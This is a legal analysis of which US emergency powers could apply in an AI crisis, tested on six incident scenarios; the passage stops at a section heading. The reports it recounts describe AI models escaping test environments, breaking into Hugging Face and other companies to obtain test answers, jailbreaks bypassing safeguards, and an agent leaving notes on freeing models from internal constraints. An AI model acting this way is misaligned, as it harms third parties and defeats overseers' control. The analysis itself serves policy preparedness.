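# Emergency legal powers governments could use in an AI crisis

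## What an emergency power is, and six incidents to test it on

An emergency power is a legal authority that a government may use only while a stated danger lasts, such as a war, an epidemic, a flood, a blackout or a financial panic. It lets officials do things that ordinary law forbids or slows down, such as calling part-time soldiers into full-time service, telling a factory which customer to serve first, or freezing a foreigner's bank account. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have many of these powers. Legislators wrote most of them long before AI was a public concern, and hardly any outside the EU's AI Act mention it. In an AI crisis, officials would therefore mostly use laws written for other purposes, and whether those laws apply would depend on their exact wording.

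The wording matters most in the United States, because American agencies have no general power to respond to danger. An agency can act only under a power that Congress gave it by statute, or on behalf of the president under a power that comes from the Constitution (a narrower source, whose limits courts enforce). In a legal analysis of possible limits on AI research and model releases, Mark and Scher (2025) state the rule in a heading: "Authority Must Flow From Congress". An official who has neither kind of power can only try to persuade people, however grave the danger.

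### The five parts of an emergency statute

Most emergency statutes have the same five parts. The trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may use the power. The declaration is the formal finding, by a president, a minister or an agency, that the trigger is met. Through delegation, a president passes the power to the agency that will use it. The fourth part is the orders the statute permits, and the fifth is the limits, which set how long the power lasts and who can review it or end it.

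The United States called up reservists after the attacks of 11 September 2001 under section 12302 of title 10, which applies "[i]n time of national emergency declared by the President", as quoted in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016). The trigger is odd because it requires only the declaration itself. President George W. Bush declared an emergency on 14 September, in a proclamation reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2018). The statute lets the secretaries of the military departments order units of the Ready Reserve to active duty, so no separate order was needed to delegate the power. The emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Three successive presidents had renewed it a total of seventeen times by September 2018, which suggests that the one-year limit is a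 weak constraint.

The one-year clock comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs how a president declares a national emergency and how one ends. A declaration under the Act only unlocks powers that Congress has already placed in other statutes, and the president must name the ones to be used, either in the declaration or in a later published order. Bush named nine sections. The Brennan Center (2019), a legal research institute, counted 136 provisions that a president could choose from as of September 2019. Some refer only to a "national emergency" without saying who decides that there is one. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the Act covers those too unless Congress has exempted them. The president must therefore declare an AI incident a national emergency before an agency can use such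 a power.

Ending an emergency against the president's will is harder than starting one. Each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on termination, but since 1985 termination has required a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Act does not define a national emergency. Presidents have used the Act mainly for economic sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block dealings with foreign parties, was the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 declared emergencies, according to a count cited in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024).

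Much emergency law falls outside the 1976 Act. Disasters and public health emergencies have their own statutes and declarations, and some strong powers need no declaration.

### Money, commands and information

Emergency powers can be divided into three kinds: powers to release money and help, to command companies, and to obtain information. Declaring an emergency does not necessarily grant all three. A government might have ample funds for affected hospitals but no power to have a dangerous model switched off, or it might be able to demand a developer's test results but have no authority to act on them.

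The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, happens to contain all three, and the survey by Bullock and colleagues gives an example of each. Title III is about money: in April 2020 the Defense Department used it to award $133 million for the production of N95 masks. Title I is about commands. In the same pandemic, federal agencies used it to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. Information comes under section 705, the apparent basis for a 2023 executive order by President Biden that required developers of powerful models to report on their training runs, security and safety tests. (President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.)

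Even within this Act, the conditions differ. Before the government can provide Title III funding, the president must personally determine, among other things, that the product is essential to national defence. Section 705 requires no national emergency. A finding that "the DPA applies" to an AI incident must therefore also specify which part applies. Commands can require a company to produce more of something or to stop doing something. Governments have mostly used Title I for the first purpose, but in an AI crisis they may well want the second.

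### Six test cases

The six incidents below, lettered A to F, serve as the test for every power that follows.

- Case A: A US developer sells access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Outsiders find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model so that it gives outputs its safeguards were meant to block, and use it for cyberattack work. Officials ask the developer to withdraw the model, and the developer declines.
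- Case B: Models under test at a US developer break into another company's systems. Nobody told them to do it.
- Case C: AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, disrupt hospitals, water supplies and payments in several states. There is no fire, flood or explosion. For some days nobody can tell who is running the agents, if anyone is.
- Case D: A foreign company has published the weights of a model, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. After a great many downloads the model proves dangerous. The company can take down its own page but cannot reach the copies.
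- Case E: AI agents trading for many separate firms react to one another's sales and drive share prices down steeply within minutes. No firm intended the fall.
- Case F: The power grid is in danger. In one version an AI-run attack goes after the grid's control systems. In the other, several large data centres stop drawing power at the same moment, which is dangerous because supply and demand on a grid have to match continuously.

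Case A closely follows a real event. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order to the AI company Anthropic after outsiders had bypassed the safeguards of one of its models. Unlike the company in Case A, Anthropic complied.

Case B has already happened. The developer was OpenAI, and the other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public use. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Staff had been testing how good the models were at hacking, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The models entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, and obtained them. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable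 research prototype, which OpenAI says was never meant for release. The company has since deactivated the prototype.

The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose models were involved. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public, was still checking whether customer or partner data had been affected, and had told law enforcement. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more accounts during other tests.

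OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. But Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggest in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) that OpenAI did not know its models had entered Hugging Face's systems until Hugging Face went public roughly a week later. If they are right, a power to command would have been useless for that week, because neither the developer nor any official knew there was something to stop. They also point out that no part of the US government oversees how capable a developer's unreleased models are. By 24 August, according to the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI (2026), Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious containment failures of their own.

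Nothing on the scale of case C has a public record like that, but people have rehearsed it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation. Participants played the president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack that threatened water and power controls, among other systems. They later learned that AI agents no one controlled had carried out the attack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to plan how to find compromised systems and shut them down.

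Blame also matters legally, because IEEPA applies only to a threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Officials who do not know where the agents came from cannot be sure whether they hold that power. A president might declare the emergency anyway and leave the legal argument for later.

In Case D, an order against foreign open-weight models could take away a tool that defenders are using at the time. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading commercial models, its requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

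### What earlier surveys found, and what has changed

Lawyers had analyzed much of this law before the summer of 2026. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, considered whether the US government could use existing authority to track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. They concluded that a full regime would need new legislation. They ranked the DPA, export controls, IEEPA, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law as the most promising existing authorities, and thought the president's emergency power over communications, in a 1934 statute, was unlikely to be used. They deliberately considered a broad range of powers, including some that they expected to meet serious legal challenge.

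But that "no" was about a permanent licensing system. An order against one model during a crisis needs much less legal authority. The same survey described how the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending a company an "is informed" letter, as it did to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was the same kind of letter, applied to a model.

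A year after that survey, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) looked at preparedness for incidents in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. It found no clear thresholds in AI companies' own safety frameworks for when such an incident should set off an emergency response, and recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting. A statute can also lack a clear threshold. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) found open questions about legal authority in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as well.

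Since then the government has started to use old powers on AI models while declining to create new ones. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The order to Anthropic followed ten days later. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and describes oversight as running increasingly through existing authorities and informal coordination. The government may rely on informal coordination partly because it has few alternatives. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the president would struggle to find a clear basis in the DPA for compulsory vetting of a model with little direct connection to a specific defence effort.

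The executive order had given officials until 1 August to work out which models the voluntary review would cover. As Spencer Fane notes, the date passed with no publicly confirmed framework. Two days later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce and to other senior officials. They asked what standard a model must meet before the government restricts it, which legal authorities the administration plans to use, which agencies decide, and how a company can challenge the decision. They gave the administration 30 days to reply.

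## When an AI incident counts as a disaster under the Stafford Act

When a hurricane overwhelms a US state, most federal help comes under the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act, a 1974 statute that Congress partly rewrote and renamed in 1988. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) manages the aid. The Act allows two kinds of declaration, "major disaster" and "emergency". An AI incident that causes no physical damage could well qualify as an emergency, but it is very unlikely to qualify as a major disaster, the category that receives nearly all the money.

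### The two definitions

Both definitions are in section 5122 of title 42 of the U.S. Code. A major disaster is "any natural catastrophe", such as a hurricane or drought, "or, regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". It must happen in the United States, and the president must determine that the damage is severe enough to warrant aid beyond what states, local governments and relief organisations can provide.

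An AI incident is not a natural catastrophe on any ordinary reading, so it can qualify as a major disaster only under the second half of the definition, which covers any fire, flood, or explosion regardless of cause. If AI agents open the gates of a dam and a town floods, that flood counts just as one from a storm would. Shutting down the records system of every hospital in the state would not count, however many people died, because it is not a fire, flood, or explosion.

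An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the president determines that state and local efforts need federal help, either to protect people's lives, health, safety or property or to reduce or "avert" the danger of a catastrophe. The definition doesn't list causes or require a particular kind of damage. Because it includes the word "avert", a president can act early. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a hurricane that has not yet made landfall. Similarly, a president who learned that AI agents had got into the controls of several water systems could declare an emergency before the water supply failed.

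Congress deliberately defined "major disaster" and "emergency" differently. *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) recounts that the 1974 statute gave both terms the same list of events, ending with "other catastrophe". President Carter used that wording to declare emergencies for Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built on a chemical dump, and for the arrival of Cuban refugees by boat in 1980. Both declarations were controversial. An official of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, supported a bill to separate the two terms and told senators that the bill's definition of "emergency" would include "social, economic, or other manmade phenomena". In 1988 Congress removed "other catastrophe" from the definition of a major disaster and dropped the list from the definition of an emergency. As a result, a president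 can now declare only an emergency for a digital catastrophe that Carter might have called a major disaster in 1979.

### Who asks and who decides

The process normally starts with a request from a governor or tribal leader, who must find that the state and its local governments cannot respond effectively on their own. FEMA reviews the request and makes a recommendation to the president, who decides. The current delegation, a 1989 executive order, gives FEMA's director most of the president's functions under the Act, but not the power to declare a major disaster or an emergency.

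The president can also use that discretion to deny aid. *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026) cites Politico reporting that in July 2026 President Trump overrode federal agencies and denied aid to four Democratic-led states that met the federal requirements. The Associated Press reported in *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid* (2026) that people were routinely waiting weeks or months for approval. In case C, where hospitals and water supplies fail within days, a wait like that would leave states to handle the worst of the crisis alone.

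A president can declare an emergency without a request when the response is primarily a federal responsibility. Presidents have done so for the Oklahoma City bombing, the attack on the Pentagon in 2001, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and COVID-19. In the first three, the target or the craft was federal. The hospitals, water systems and payment firms in case C mostly belong to local governments and private owners, so a president acting without a request would need another argument, probably national security. That argument would be easier to make if officials knew a foreign state was behind the agents. A president can cover the whole country this way, as the COVID-19 declaration did.

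### What presidents have granted and refused

| Incident | Fire, flood or explosion? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | No | George H. W. Bush refused an emergency |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Explosion | Clinton declared an emergency, then a major disaster |
| Crash of TWA Flight 800, 1996 | Explosion | Clinton refused a major disaster |
| West Virginia chemical spill, 2014 | No | Obama declared an emergency |
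| Flint water crisis, 2016 | No | Obama declared an emergency and refused a major disaster |
| COVID-19, 2020 | No | Trump declared an emergency nationwide, then major disasters in every state |
| East Palestine derailment, 2023 | Fire | Biden refused a major disaster |

The lead contamination of drinking water in Flint, Michigan, is the closest of these cases to a purely digital incident, because its cause was man-made and it involved no fire, flood or explosion. Governor Rick Snyder requested both an emergency declaration and a major disaster declaration on 14 January 2016. Two days later, President Obama granted only the emergency declaration. According to the State of Michigan's *President Obama grants Gov. Rick Snyder's request for emergency declaration in Flint* (2016), the major disaster request was refused because the law requires a natural event, fire, flood or explosion.

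Snyder appealed. In his letter, which Eggert reported on for the Associated Press, he called this a "narrow reading". He argued that qualities within the water had flooded and damaged the city's infrastructure over a long period, and that lead contamination was itself a natural process. Obama rejected the appeal two days later, according to the timeline in the State of Michigan's *Gov. Rick Snyder appeals denial of federal funding for Flint* (2016). After that, a governor would have little hope of obtaining a disaster declaration by arguing that a surge of malicious network traffic counts as a flood.

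The word "natural" has been interpreted more broadly. Before the pandemic, public health incidents had received only emergency declarations under the 1988 wording, according to *Stafford Act Assistance for Public Health Incidents*. New York and New Jersey received them for West Nile virus in 2000. In 2020, President Trump approved major disaster declarations for COVID-19 in all 50 states, the first for any infectious disease, although Congress had not changed the definition. A future president might do the same for AI agents that copy themselves from machine to machine, by arguing that they spread like a disease. That argument would be weaker because software, unlike a virus, is not natural.

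A fire or an explosion does not guarantee a major disaster declaration. TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island after fuel vapour exploded in a wing tank, killing all 230 people on board. In East Palestine, Ohio, several derailed train cars burned. Neither event received a declaration, probably because the Act's definition also requires damage severe enough to warrant major disaster aid.

### Case C with and without an explosion

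Suppose first that the AI agents in case C only disrupt computers. Hospitals turn patients away, water plants stop and card payments fail, but there is no fire, flood or explosion. This is not a major disaster. It can be an emergency if the president finds that the states need federal help to protect lives, property, health or safety. That finding would not be difficult with hospitals and water plants out of action. In *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023), FEMA told emergency managers only that such incidents "may or may not meet the criteria" for either declaration.

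In this version it does not matter that nobody knows who is running the agents. IEEPA requires a threat with a foreign source, but a Stafford emergency requires only a need for help. FEMA's guide notes that responders may be well into handling the consequences before they realise the cause is digital.

Now suppose that the agents also tamper with the controls at a chemical plant, and it explodes. The explosion qualifies "regardless of cause", so the governor of that state can request a major disaster declaration. But the Act describes this aid as relief for the damage and suffering "caused thereby", meaning by the explosion. On a plain reading, the neighbourhood around the plant could get the full range of aid, while a hospital 200 miles away, with its records still locked, would have to rely on the emergency declaration, even though the agents may have done far more harm there.

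The United States had a milder series of failures in mid-November 2026, when Microsoft's email service went down, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all planes for more than four hours, and several banks and other large companies had outages within days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that these were separate faults linked to maintenance and technical changes. *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages* (Ma, 2026) reported that two FEMA officials told the Washington Post they had trouble believing it was a coincidence. A president could have declared an emergency without settling whether the failures were connected. Showing a need for federal help would have been harder, since FEMA has little to offer a governor dealing with grounded planes and email outages.

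The other cases are less suited to the Act. The attack on the grid in case F could justify an emergency declaration if it cut off power, and a major disaster declaration if equipment caught fire and the fire did enough damage. In case E the loss is a fall in share prices, and it is hard to see which state or local efforts federal aid would supplement.

### What each declaration releases

The Act caps emergency aid at $5 million for each emergency. The president can exceed the cap if there is a continuing and immediate risk to lives, property or public health, but must then report to Congress. Flint's declaration provided water, filters, replacement cartridges and test kits for up to 90 days, with the state covering 25 per cent of the cost. In case C, similar aid might be bottled water for towns whose treatment plants had stopped. FEMA's guide suggests that a place hit by a cyber incident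 may also need hardware, software, outside security firms and extra staff.

A major disaster declaration can make the full set of programmes available: repairs and emergency work for governments and nonprofit organisations, aid to individuals and households, and grants to reduce future damage. FEMA says aid to individuals is "extremely rare" in emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government committed $94 million to emergencies in the 2023 fiscal year and about $37.7 billion to major disasters, roughly 400 times as much.

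In March 2016 Michigan Governor Rick Snyder asked FEMA to reconsider its refusal to give Flint residents aid from the Individuals and Households Program, which can pay for uninsured damage to a home, including its water system. FEMA denied the appeal, saying this aid was "not appropriate" (Michigan Public, *FEMA denies appeal for federal money for Flint homeowners*, 2016). FEMA would probably give the same answer to a family that lost wages or paid for private care because of a digital incident.

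The Act mostly excludes companies too. Its aid goes to governments, tribes, nonprofits and households. A nonprofit hospital could therefore benefit in case C, but a bank or a privately owned water company could not claim for its own losses. Businesses may be able to get disaster loans under another law, and a separate fund exists for significant cyber incidents.

The same gap exists for terrorism. A gas attack could kill hundreds of people without causing a fire or an explosion. *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists changes that advocates might seek, including adding such attacks to the definition of a major disaster and offering some household aid and business loans in emergencies. Extending household aid to emergencies would help whatever the cause, while adding terrorism to the definition would not help in case C if the agents turned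 out to have no one behind them.

### No power over the developer

A Stafford declaration gives officials no authority over an AI company. It lets FEMA spend money, send supplies and staff, and assign tasks to other federal agencies. It does not let anyone order a developer to withdraw a model, hand over its logs or stop a test. The Act is therefore no use to officials who want to overrule the developer in case A or contain the models in case B. In case D it might pay for some of the damage, while the downloaded copies stayed in use. Even in case C, FEMA could bring water to a town but could not make a cloud company shut off the computers on which the agents were running. (The Act's part on preparedness uses a wider term, "hazard", which under section 5195a of the U.S. Code's title 42 includes an "accidental or man-caused event". That matters mainly because the DPA, which does reach companies,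 refers to Stafford Act preparedness.)

FEMA can also work without a declaration. The president or the secretary of homeland security can tell it to coordinate the federal response to an incident while another agency leads and usually pays FEMA's costs. Before 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date, FEMA led planning for failures across the emergency services, which was close to a rehearsal for case C. But the arrangement can leave it unclear who is in charge. After letters containing anthrax reached Congress in 2001, FEMA gave technical advice but had no formal coordinating authority, and the Capitol Police Board eventually hired an outside consultant to take command.

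### Changes at FEMA

In June 2026 both definitions still had their 1988 wording, but FEMA, which administers the Act, had lost 22 per cent of its staff since January 2025, leaving 20,300. At the start of the 2025 hurricane season, only 12 per cent of its incident workforce was available to respond to a new disaster. In May 2026 a review council appointed by Trump recommended paying states faster but making it harder for them to qualify, and reserving money for the most damaging storms, floods and wildfires. The plan does not obviously cover digital incidents. Cameron Hamilton, whom the Senate confirmed in August as FEMA's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term, is responsible for acting on the recommendations.

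Proposals in Congress range from making FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it and giving states block grants. One large reform bill passed a House committee in 2025 but had not reached a floor vote by mid-July 2026, according to Davidson's *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (2026). On 20 October the administration's disaster chief said that states must build up their reserves and capabilities to handle most disasters without federal help, in remarks that Politico reported and Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026) quoted.

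## When an AI incident counts as a significant cyber incident

The Stafford Act offers little to a private company hurt by an AI incident, but the newer Cyber Response and Recovery Act, which became law in November 2021, covers businesses as well as governments. It lets the secretary of homeland security declare a "significant incident" and draw on a special fund to help the victims, even if there was no fire, flood or explosion. A break-in to computers by an AI model will usually meet the Act's definition of an incident, but the same damage may not if an AI agent causes it using access its owner gave it.

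### What the secretary has to find

The Act borrows its definition of "incident" from an older law on how federal agencies protect their own information. Under that definition, in title 44 of the U.S. Code, an occurrence is an incident if it passes either of two tests:

- Jeopardy: it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system.
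- Violation: it breaks, or imminently threatens to break, a law, a security policy, a security procedure or an acceptable use policy.

Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information, and availability means that people can reliably get it when they need it. An attack that locks a hospital's records therefore counts even if nobody reads them.

The incident must also be significant, meaning that it causes, or is likely to cause, "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Several related incidents can count together. The Act excludes national security systems, such as those that command military forces, and certain other defence and intelligence systems.

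The secretary must find that a significant incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that resources other than the fund are probably not enough to deal with it. The Act forbids the secretary to delegate this decision and requires consultation with the national cyber director, a White House official who cannot veto it. The secretary does not need a governor's request or the president's signature, so a declaration could come much faster than one under the Stafford Act.

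A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the U.S. Code sets no limit on renewals. The secretary must notify Congress immediately, publish the declaration within 72 hours and report in full within 180 days. The notice to Congress must identify the perpetrator only "if known". In case C, officials could therefore act before they knew who was running the agents.

### What the declaration allows

The declaration makes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, the coordinator of "asset response". This means helping the victim recover rather than pursuing the attacker, and it includes giving technical advice and working out whether damage in one sector will spread to others. Police and other investigators keep their own powers, and CISA coordinates with them.

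The fund can pay for analysing malicious software, searching networks for intruders and strengthening network defences. It can also provide grants for new hardware, software and contract staff. Private companies are eligible, such as a commercial hospital chain in case C, and CISA can choose whether to charge them.

All of this help is voluntary. In its report on the bill, *Cyber Response and Recovery Act* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs accepted the Congressional Budget Office's view that the bill placed no mandates on companies. A victim can refuse CISA's help, and a cloud company whose servers the agents are using can ignore CISA's requests.

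### The money, and whether anyone has used it

Congress authorised $20 million a year until September 2028 and has appropriated that amount for each fiscal year from 2022 to 2026. The department's inspector general receives $50,000 of this each year, which leaves $19.95 million a year, or $99.75 million over the five years.

CISA had apparently committed none of it by 30 September 2025, the end of fiscal 2025. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) shows the 2023 instalment still uncommitted on that date. OpenOMB, a website that publishes the White House budget office's releases of money to agencies, shows the same for the 2022 and 2024 instalments. The White House's April budget (2026) records no commitments in fiscal 2025 and about $80 million left at the end of that year. The fund received another $20 million for 2026, and the budget estimates that CISA would commit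 $20 million that year. It includes no new money for 2027. About $80 million to $100 million therefore remains, depending on how much of the estimated $20 million CISA committed.

The secretary appears never to have made a declaration. The untouched balance is good evidence of that for the years up to September 2025, because before declaring an incident, the secretary must find that other resources will not be enough. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Even if CISA did commit the $20 million, that would not prove the secretary had made a declaration, since the Act allows some spending in advance, such as on standby contracts with firms that respond to cyber incidents. But the secretary would have had to publish any declaration, and none is publicly known.

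The money lapses on 30 September 2028 and the powers on 15 November 2028. Unless Congress changes the dates, the secretary will still be able to declare an incident in the six weeks between those dates but will have no appropriated money left to commit.

Even now the fund is small, holding roughly what the government committed in fiscal 2023 to Stafford Act emergencies, the Act's minor category. The White House budget would also shrink CISA from 3,291 full-time posts in 2025 to 2,528 in 2027. A secretary could then more easily find that existing resources are insufficient, but CISA would have more trouble delivering the help.

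### Models that break in

Case B passes the jeopardy test. According to CNAS, OpenAI's models used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Logging in with a stolen password is access without lawful authority. The definition covers any "occurrence" and does not mention intent, so the intrusion qualifies even though nobody told the models to break in.

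A developer's permission to run a hacking test makes no difference either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company in an internal test, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Meta's permission did not cover that website, because only the real company could authorise an attack on it. Meta said that Irregular, a contractor on the tests, had wrongly let the model reach the internet. Anthropic blamed the same misconfiguration for three intrusions by its own models.

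The July intrusion at Hugging Face was an incident, but it almost certainly didn't justify a declaration. Significance is harder to establish, because the modest damage is hard to describe as demonstrable harm to the economy or public safety. "Public confidence" is a looser standard, and a secretary might treat the summer's intrusions as one group of related incidents, particularly those that shared Irregular's error. But Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and patched the flaws itself, so it would have been difficult to find that it needed the fund. The same break-in at a company that processes card payments might have justified a declaration.

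### Agents that do damage with permission

Suppose two AI agents each erase a hospital's patient records. One got in with a stolen password. The other belongs to the hospital's own IT department, which gave it administrator rights and told it to free up storage space. The patients are in equal danger. The first agent clearly passes the jeopardy test, but whether the second does depends on what "without lawful authority" refers to.

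If it refers to access, there was no jeopardy in the legal sense, because the hospital owned the system and had given the agent the right to delete files. The loss is then more like an employee's mistake than an attack. The Senate committee's report gives this reading some support, because it describes the bill as a response to a "serious cyber attack" and cites ransomware at energy and food-processing facilities. But the committee issued that report in December 2022, more than a year after the Act became law, and the Act's definition does not mention attacks.

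The phrase can also refer to the harm. This reading fits the wording better, because the phrase grammatically describes how an occurrence jeopardises information rather than how somebody gained access. Under this reading, a hospital that permits an AI agent to delete old files has not authorised it to destroy patient records. The reading is difficult to apply when the instructions were vague. If the hospital told the agent to free as much space as possible and set no limits, it is hard to say when the agent exceeded its authority.

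The violation test avoids the problem, because it does not depend on authority at all. If the hospital's security procedures required a person to approve large deletions, the agent broke them, and that is an incident. The deletion might also break a law on keeping medical records. The odd result is that a hospital with strict written rules for its agents is better protected than one that never wrote any, even if they suffer identical harm. (The separate statute on mandatory cyber incident reports uses a definition without the violation test, so some damage could qualify for money without triggering a duty to report it.)

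The definition also does not specify whose policies count. If a developer's terms of use count, much harmful behaviour by commercial models would qualify, because those terms usually forbid customers from using the model to cause harm. But these terms bind the customer, and in this example the customer did not break them.

Some behaviour is harder still to classify. CNAS cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes in the company's infrastructure on how models could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. The notes were apparently meant for future versions of the agent. An agent that is allowed to write files can leave such notes without breaking in, and the notes do no damage by themselves. They might amount to an imminent threat, but only if a later model is likely to find them and act on them.

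The department's own lawyers would probably settle these questions, because few people have a reason to sue over voluntary help. The main legal risk for officials is spending the fund on something that is not an incident, a purpose Congress had not approved. A cautious secretary would therefore look for a broken law or security rule, and would probably find one after a serious failure.

### Case C, with and without an intruder

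Case C is clearly significant. If the agents broke in, the secretary can make a declaration. If they were the victims' own agents, a product that hospitals, utilities and banks had all installed and that started to malfunction after an update, the secretary would have to rely on the violation test or on the broader reading of "without lawful authority". Officials might not know in the first days which of these had happened. The secretary could reasonably make a declaration on the assumption of a break-in and revisit the question before renewing it.

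The outages of November 2026 show how much disruption is possible without an intruder. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that no cyberattack was tied to the grounding of planes (Starks 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). If a maintenance error was the cause, the outage probably was not an incident under the Act unless somebody broke a security procedure. Specialists do not always separate outages from cyber incidents. Leiserson's testimony to two House subcommittees (2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*) used three cyber incidents and one technology outage to illustrate the challenges facing cybersecurity.

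The same distinction applies in case F. An AI-run attack on the grid's control systems is an incident, but a data centre that stops drawing power does not cause one, because its operator is normally free to switch off its own equipment. In case E, the losses do not come from an incident, however large they are, because the trading agents use their accounts as their firms intended and the exchange's computers keep working.

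### An AI fund on the same lines

Some proposals would extend cyber law and planning to AI. CNAS suggests expanding the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to cover the risk that AI systems pursue goals their deployers did not intend. Its earlier report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, recommends that AI companies help update CISA's incident response playbooks, and that government and industry hold regular exercises and review incidents afterwards. These recommendations cover planning and coordination, and a fund like the one for cyber incidents would also give officials money to spend on the first day of an AI incident.

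The power to sign standby contracts would be the most useful part to copy. Few people can work out what a frontier model did inside a network and why, and a government that waits for a crisis to start hiring them will be too late. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main source of technical expertise on advanced AI, receives about $10 million a year, according to CNAS. That is roughly an eighth of the unused money in the cyber fund.

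A published declaration must not name any affected company, which makes sense when the company is the victim of a break-in. But when a model malfunctions, its other customers need to know which model to switch off, so an AI version of this rule should make clear that officials can name the model and its developer.

The definition would need a bigger change. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would define incidents regardless of whether the AI had permission to act. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose national security risks. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not disable critical systems, and a hospital's own agent disabled one, that would count as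 an incident whatever permissions the agent had.

That works better as a trigger for reporting than for spending. A worrying test result could weaken a developer's claim without hurting anyone, so a fund would still need the Act's requirement of demonstrable harm. Coverage would also depend on what the developer chose to claim, much as the violation test depends on a hospital's policies. Because Ortega deals with models after public release, the regime would not have covered the unreleased prototype in the July intrusion.

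A simpler change would keep the Act's list of harms and cover damage by an AI system "whether or not" it had permission to use the computers involved. The Act would then cover the hospital's own agent, but taxpayers might also pay to clean up after companies that gave their agents far too much access. Charging those companies, as the present Act allows, would reduce that problem.

The more serious objection is that money does not stop a system that is still running. In case C, CISA could pay a team to clear the agents out of a hospital's network, but the agents could return an hour later from a cloud company's servers. The objection is weaker when people cooperate. Victims control their own networks, and most would welcome help disconnecting and rebuilding them. A developer may also choose to switch off a model, as OpenAI did with its prototype. A fund could encourage cooperation by compensating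 a cloud company for business lost by shutting down servers, though the present Act does not clearly allow such payments. But in case A the developer has already refused, and a fund for victims gives officials no way to overrule it.

Under Ortega's proposal, which goes further than the present Act, developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could later demand access to the model and require security changes across the industry. During the emergency, however, its task would be to "coordinate" containment, the verb the 2021 Act uses for CISA. Congress would have to add an express power to order the developer or the cloud company to shut down a running system whose operator refused to stop it.

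## What counts as national defence under the Defense Production Act

The DPA lets officials give orders to companies, which neither the Stafford Act nor the cyber fund does. To use it in an AI crisis, officials must show a link to "national defense", which is usually easy because Congress has widened the term to include hospitals, water systems and the computers that run them. The limits on what they may then order are a greater obstacle. The Act works well for making a company supply something it already sells, but it is a doubtful basis for making a company change a model and a poor one for making it switch a model off.

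### How Congress widened the definition

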